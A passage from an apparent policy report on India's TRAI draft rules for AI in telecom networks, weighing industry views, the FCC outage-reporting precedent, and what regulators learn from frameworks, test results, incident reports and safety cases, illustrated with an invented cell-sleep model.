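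TRAI's draft adopts several of these ideas, including risk classes and compulsory reports of serious incidents. Published accounts of the draft don't mention legal protection for those who report, which leaves one of the main barriers in place.

Agarwal and Nene also suggest that regulators could judge operators by performance and fairness instead of demanding details of a model's design. This would protect trade secrets, and it makes sense for frequent problems, such as slow downloads in poor districts. It is less suitable for rare disasters. A cell-sleep model can have perfect results for five years because there has been no severe storm, and until there is one, only tests can show how the model would perform.

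### What operators and suppliers say

No operator appears to have published its response to TRAI's draft by late November 2026, but responses to TRAI's 2022 consultation on AI give some idea of the industry's concerns. In a joint response, the trade association NASSCOM and the data security body DSCI (2022) pointed out that many of the questions weren't specific to telecoms. The operator TTL (2022) called the lack of a data protection law a major obstacle to adopting AI, because operators didn't know which rules would apply. Parliament passed such a law the following year. Both comments suggest that companies would want one consistent set of duties instead of overlapping demands from several agencies, though neither is an argument against disclosure.

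In the United States, many companies opposed the FCC's 2004 extension of outage reporting. They argued that voluntary reporting would be enough and that detailed reports could expose weaknesses in their networks. The FCC agreed that the reports could expose weaknesses, so it made them confidential. It still required companies to report, because a voluntary trial had produced too little useful information.

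A study of the EU's AI Act found that companies also tend to prefer less binding rules for AI in general (Agarwal and colleagues). This preference serves their interests, but their practical objections may still be valid. Suppliers have legitimate trade secrets, and paperwork takes engineers' time away from testing models. Disclosure can also create useful work. Khaitan & Co expect that TRAI's draft could lead operators to reassess AI systems they already use, which might uncover models that nobody has tested for years.

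### Which form of disclosure tells a regulator most?

A regulator could ask for the framework alone or with other evidence. The table gives invented examples of what the regulator could learn about the cell-sleep model in each case.

| What the operator discloses | Example | What the regulator can learn | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework alone | "We test every version on storms left out of its training data" | Whether the method has obvious gaps | Whether the operator follows the method, or whether the model passes |
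| Framework and test results | "Version 12 woke all cells in time in 58 of 60 simulated storms" | How well this version copes with known hazards | Whether the simulated storms are realistic |
| Framework and incidents | "Version 12 left a valley without service for three hours" | Which real failures the method missed | How the model would handle events that haven't happened yet |
| Safety case | "Version 12 can't leave an inhabited area without emergency coverage, for these reasons" | Which assumptions the operator's claim depends on | Whether the argument leaves out a hazard |

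A regulator that sees only the framework can ask good questions, such as why the simulated storms never cut off the load counters. But it can't tell from the framework whether the operator runs the tests.

A regulator learns much more from test results than from the framework alone. Two failures in 60 simulated storms mean a failure rate of about 3%, but with so few storms the true rate could be as high as 10%. The regulator should then ask what the two storms had in common. If both cut off the load counters, the operator has found a specific weakness that it can fix.

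Results from different operators are comparable only if the operators ran similar tests. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification into layers, each more specific than the last. A law that requires robustness therefore still needs a procedure that specifies which storms to simulate. The regulator could supply a small common set of storms for every operator to simulate in addition to its own.

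Incident reports reveal mistakes in the framework. Suppose an operator claims that a hard limit protects every cell needed for emergency calls, and then a valley loses its only cell. Either the limit failed or the list of protected cells was wrong. The regulator can ask other operators to check for the same problem the next day. Reports of near misses are valuable for the same reason, and near misses are more common.

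A safety case connects all this evidence to one claim. For version 12, the claim might depend on four things: the list of protected cells is complete, the hard limit blocks every forbidden command, sleeping cells wake within three minutes of a surge, and the limit and the wake-up system keep working if the model fails. The operator gives evidence for each, and the regulator can concentrate on the weakest. In the valley, the weakest would be the list of protected cells, which work on the model could not have corrected.

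Safety cases take a lot of work, so regulators should require them only for models that could stop a critical network function. To avoid repeating the failures of the Nimrod safety case, each one should list the unresolved hazards on its first page, include the evidence against its claim and state the model version it covers. The operator should also have to state which changes would invalidate the case, such as retraining the model or closing a neighbouring site.

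For most other models that act on the network, the regulator would learn more from a short inventory entry, the latest test results and prompt incident reports than from a long framework. The inventory should come first, because it takes little work to compile and is the only one of these records that reliably shows when several operators depend on the same product.

Some details should stay at the operator's offices, where inspectors can read them:

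- the locations of protected cells and the hospitals or other sites that depend on them
- the exact thresholds that trigger an alarm or the fallback
- the model's design, parameters and training data
- weaknesses that the operator hasn't fixed yet

If an unfixed weakness also affects other operators, the regulator should warn them privately and publish nothing about it until it is fixed. The regulator can safely publish the kinds of test it expects, the minimum results, and yearly totals of incidents and lost service. Researchers and customers could then see whether the regulator is using the information it collects.
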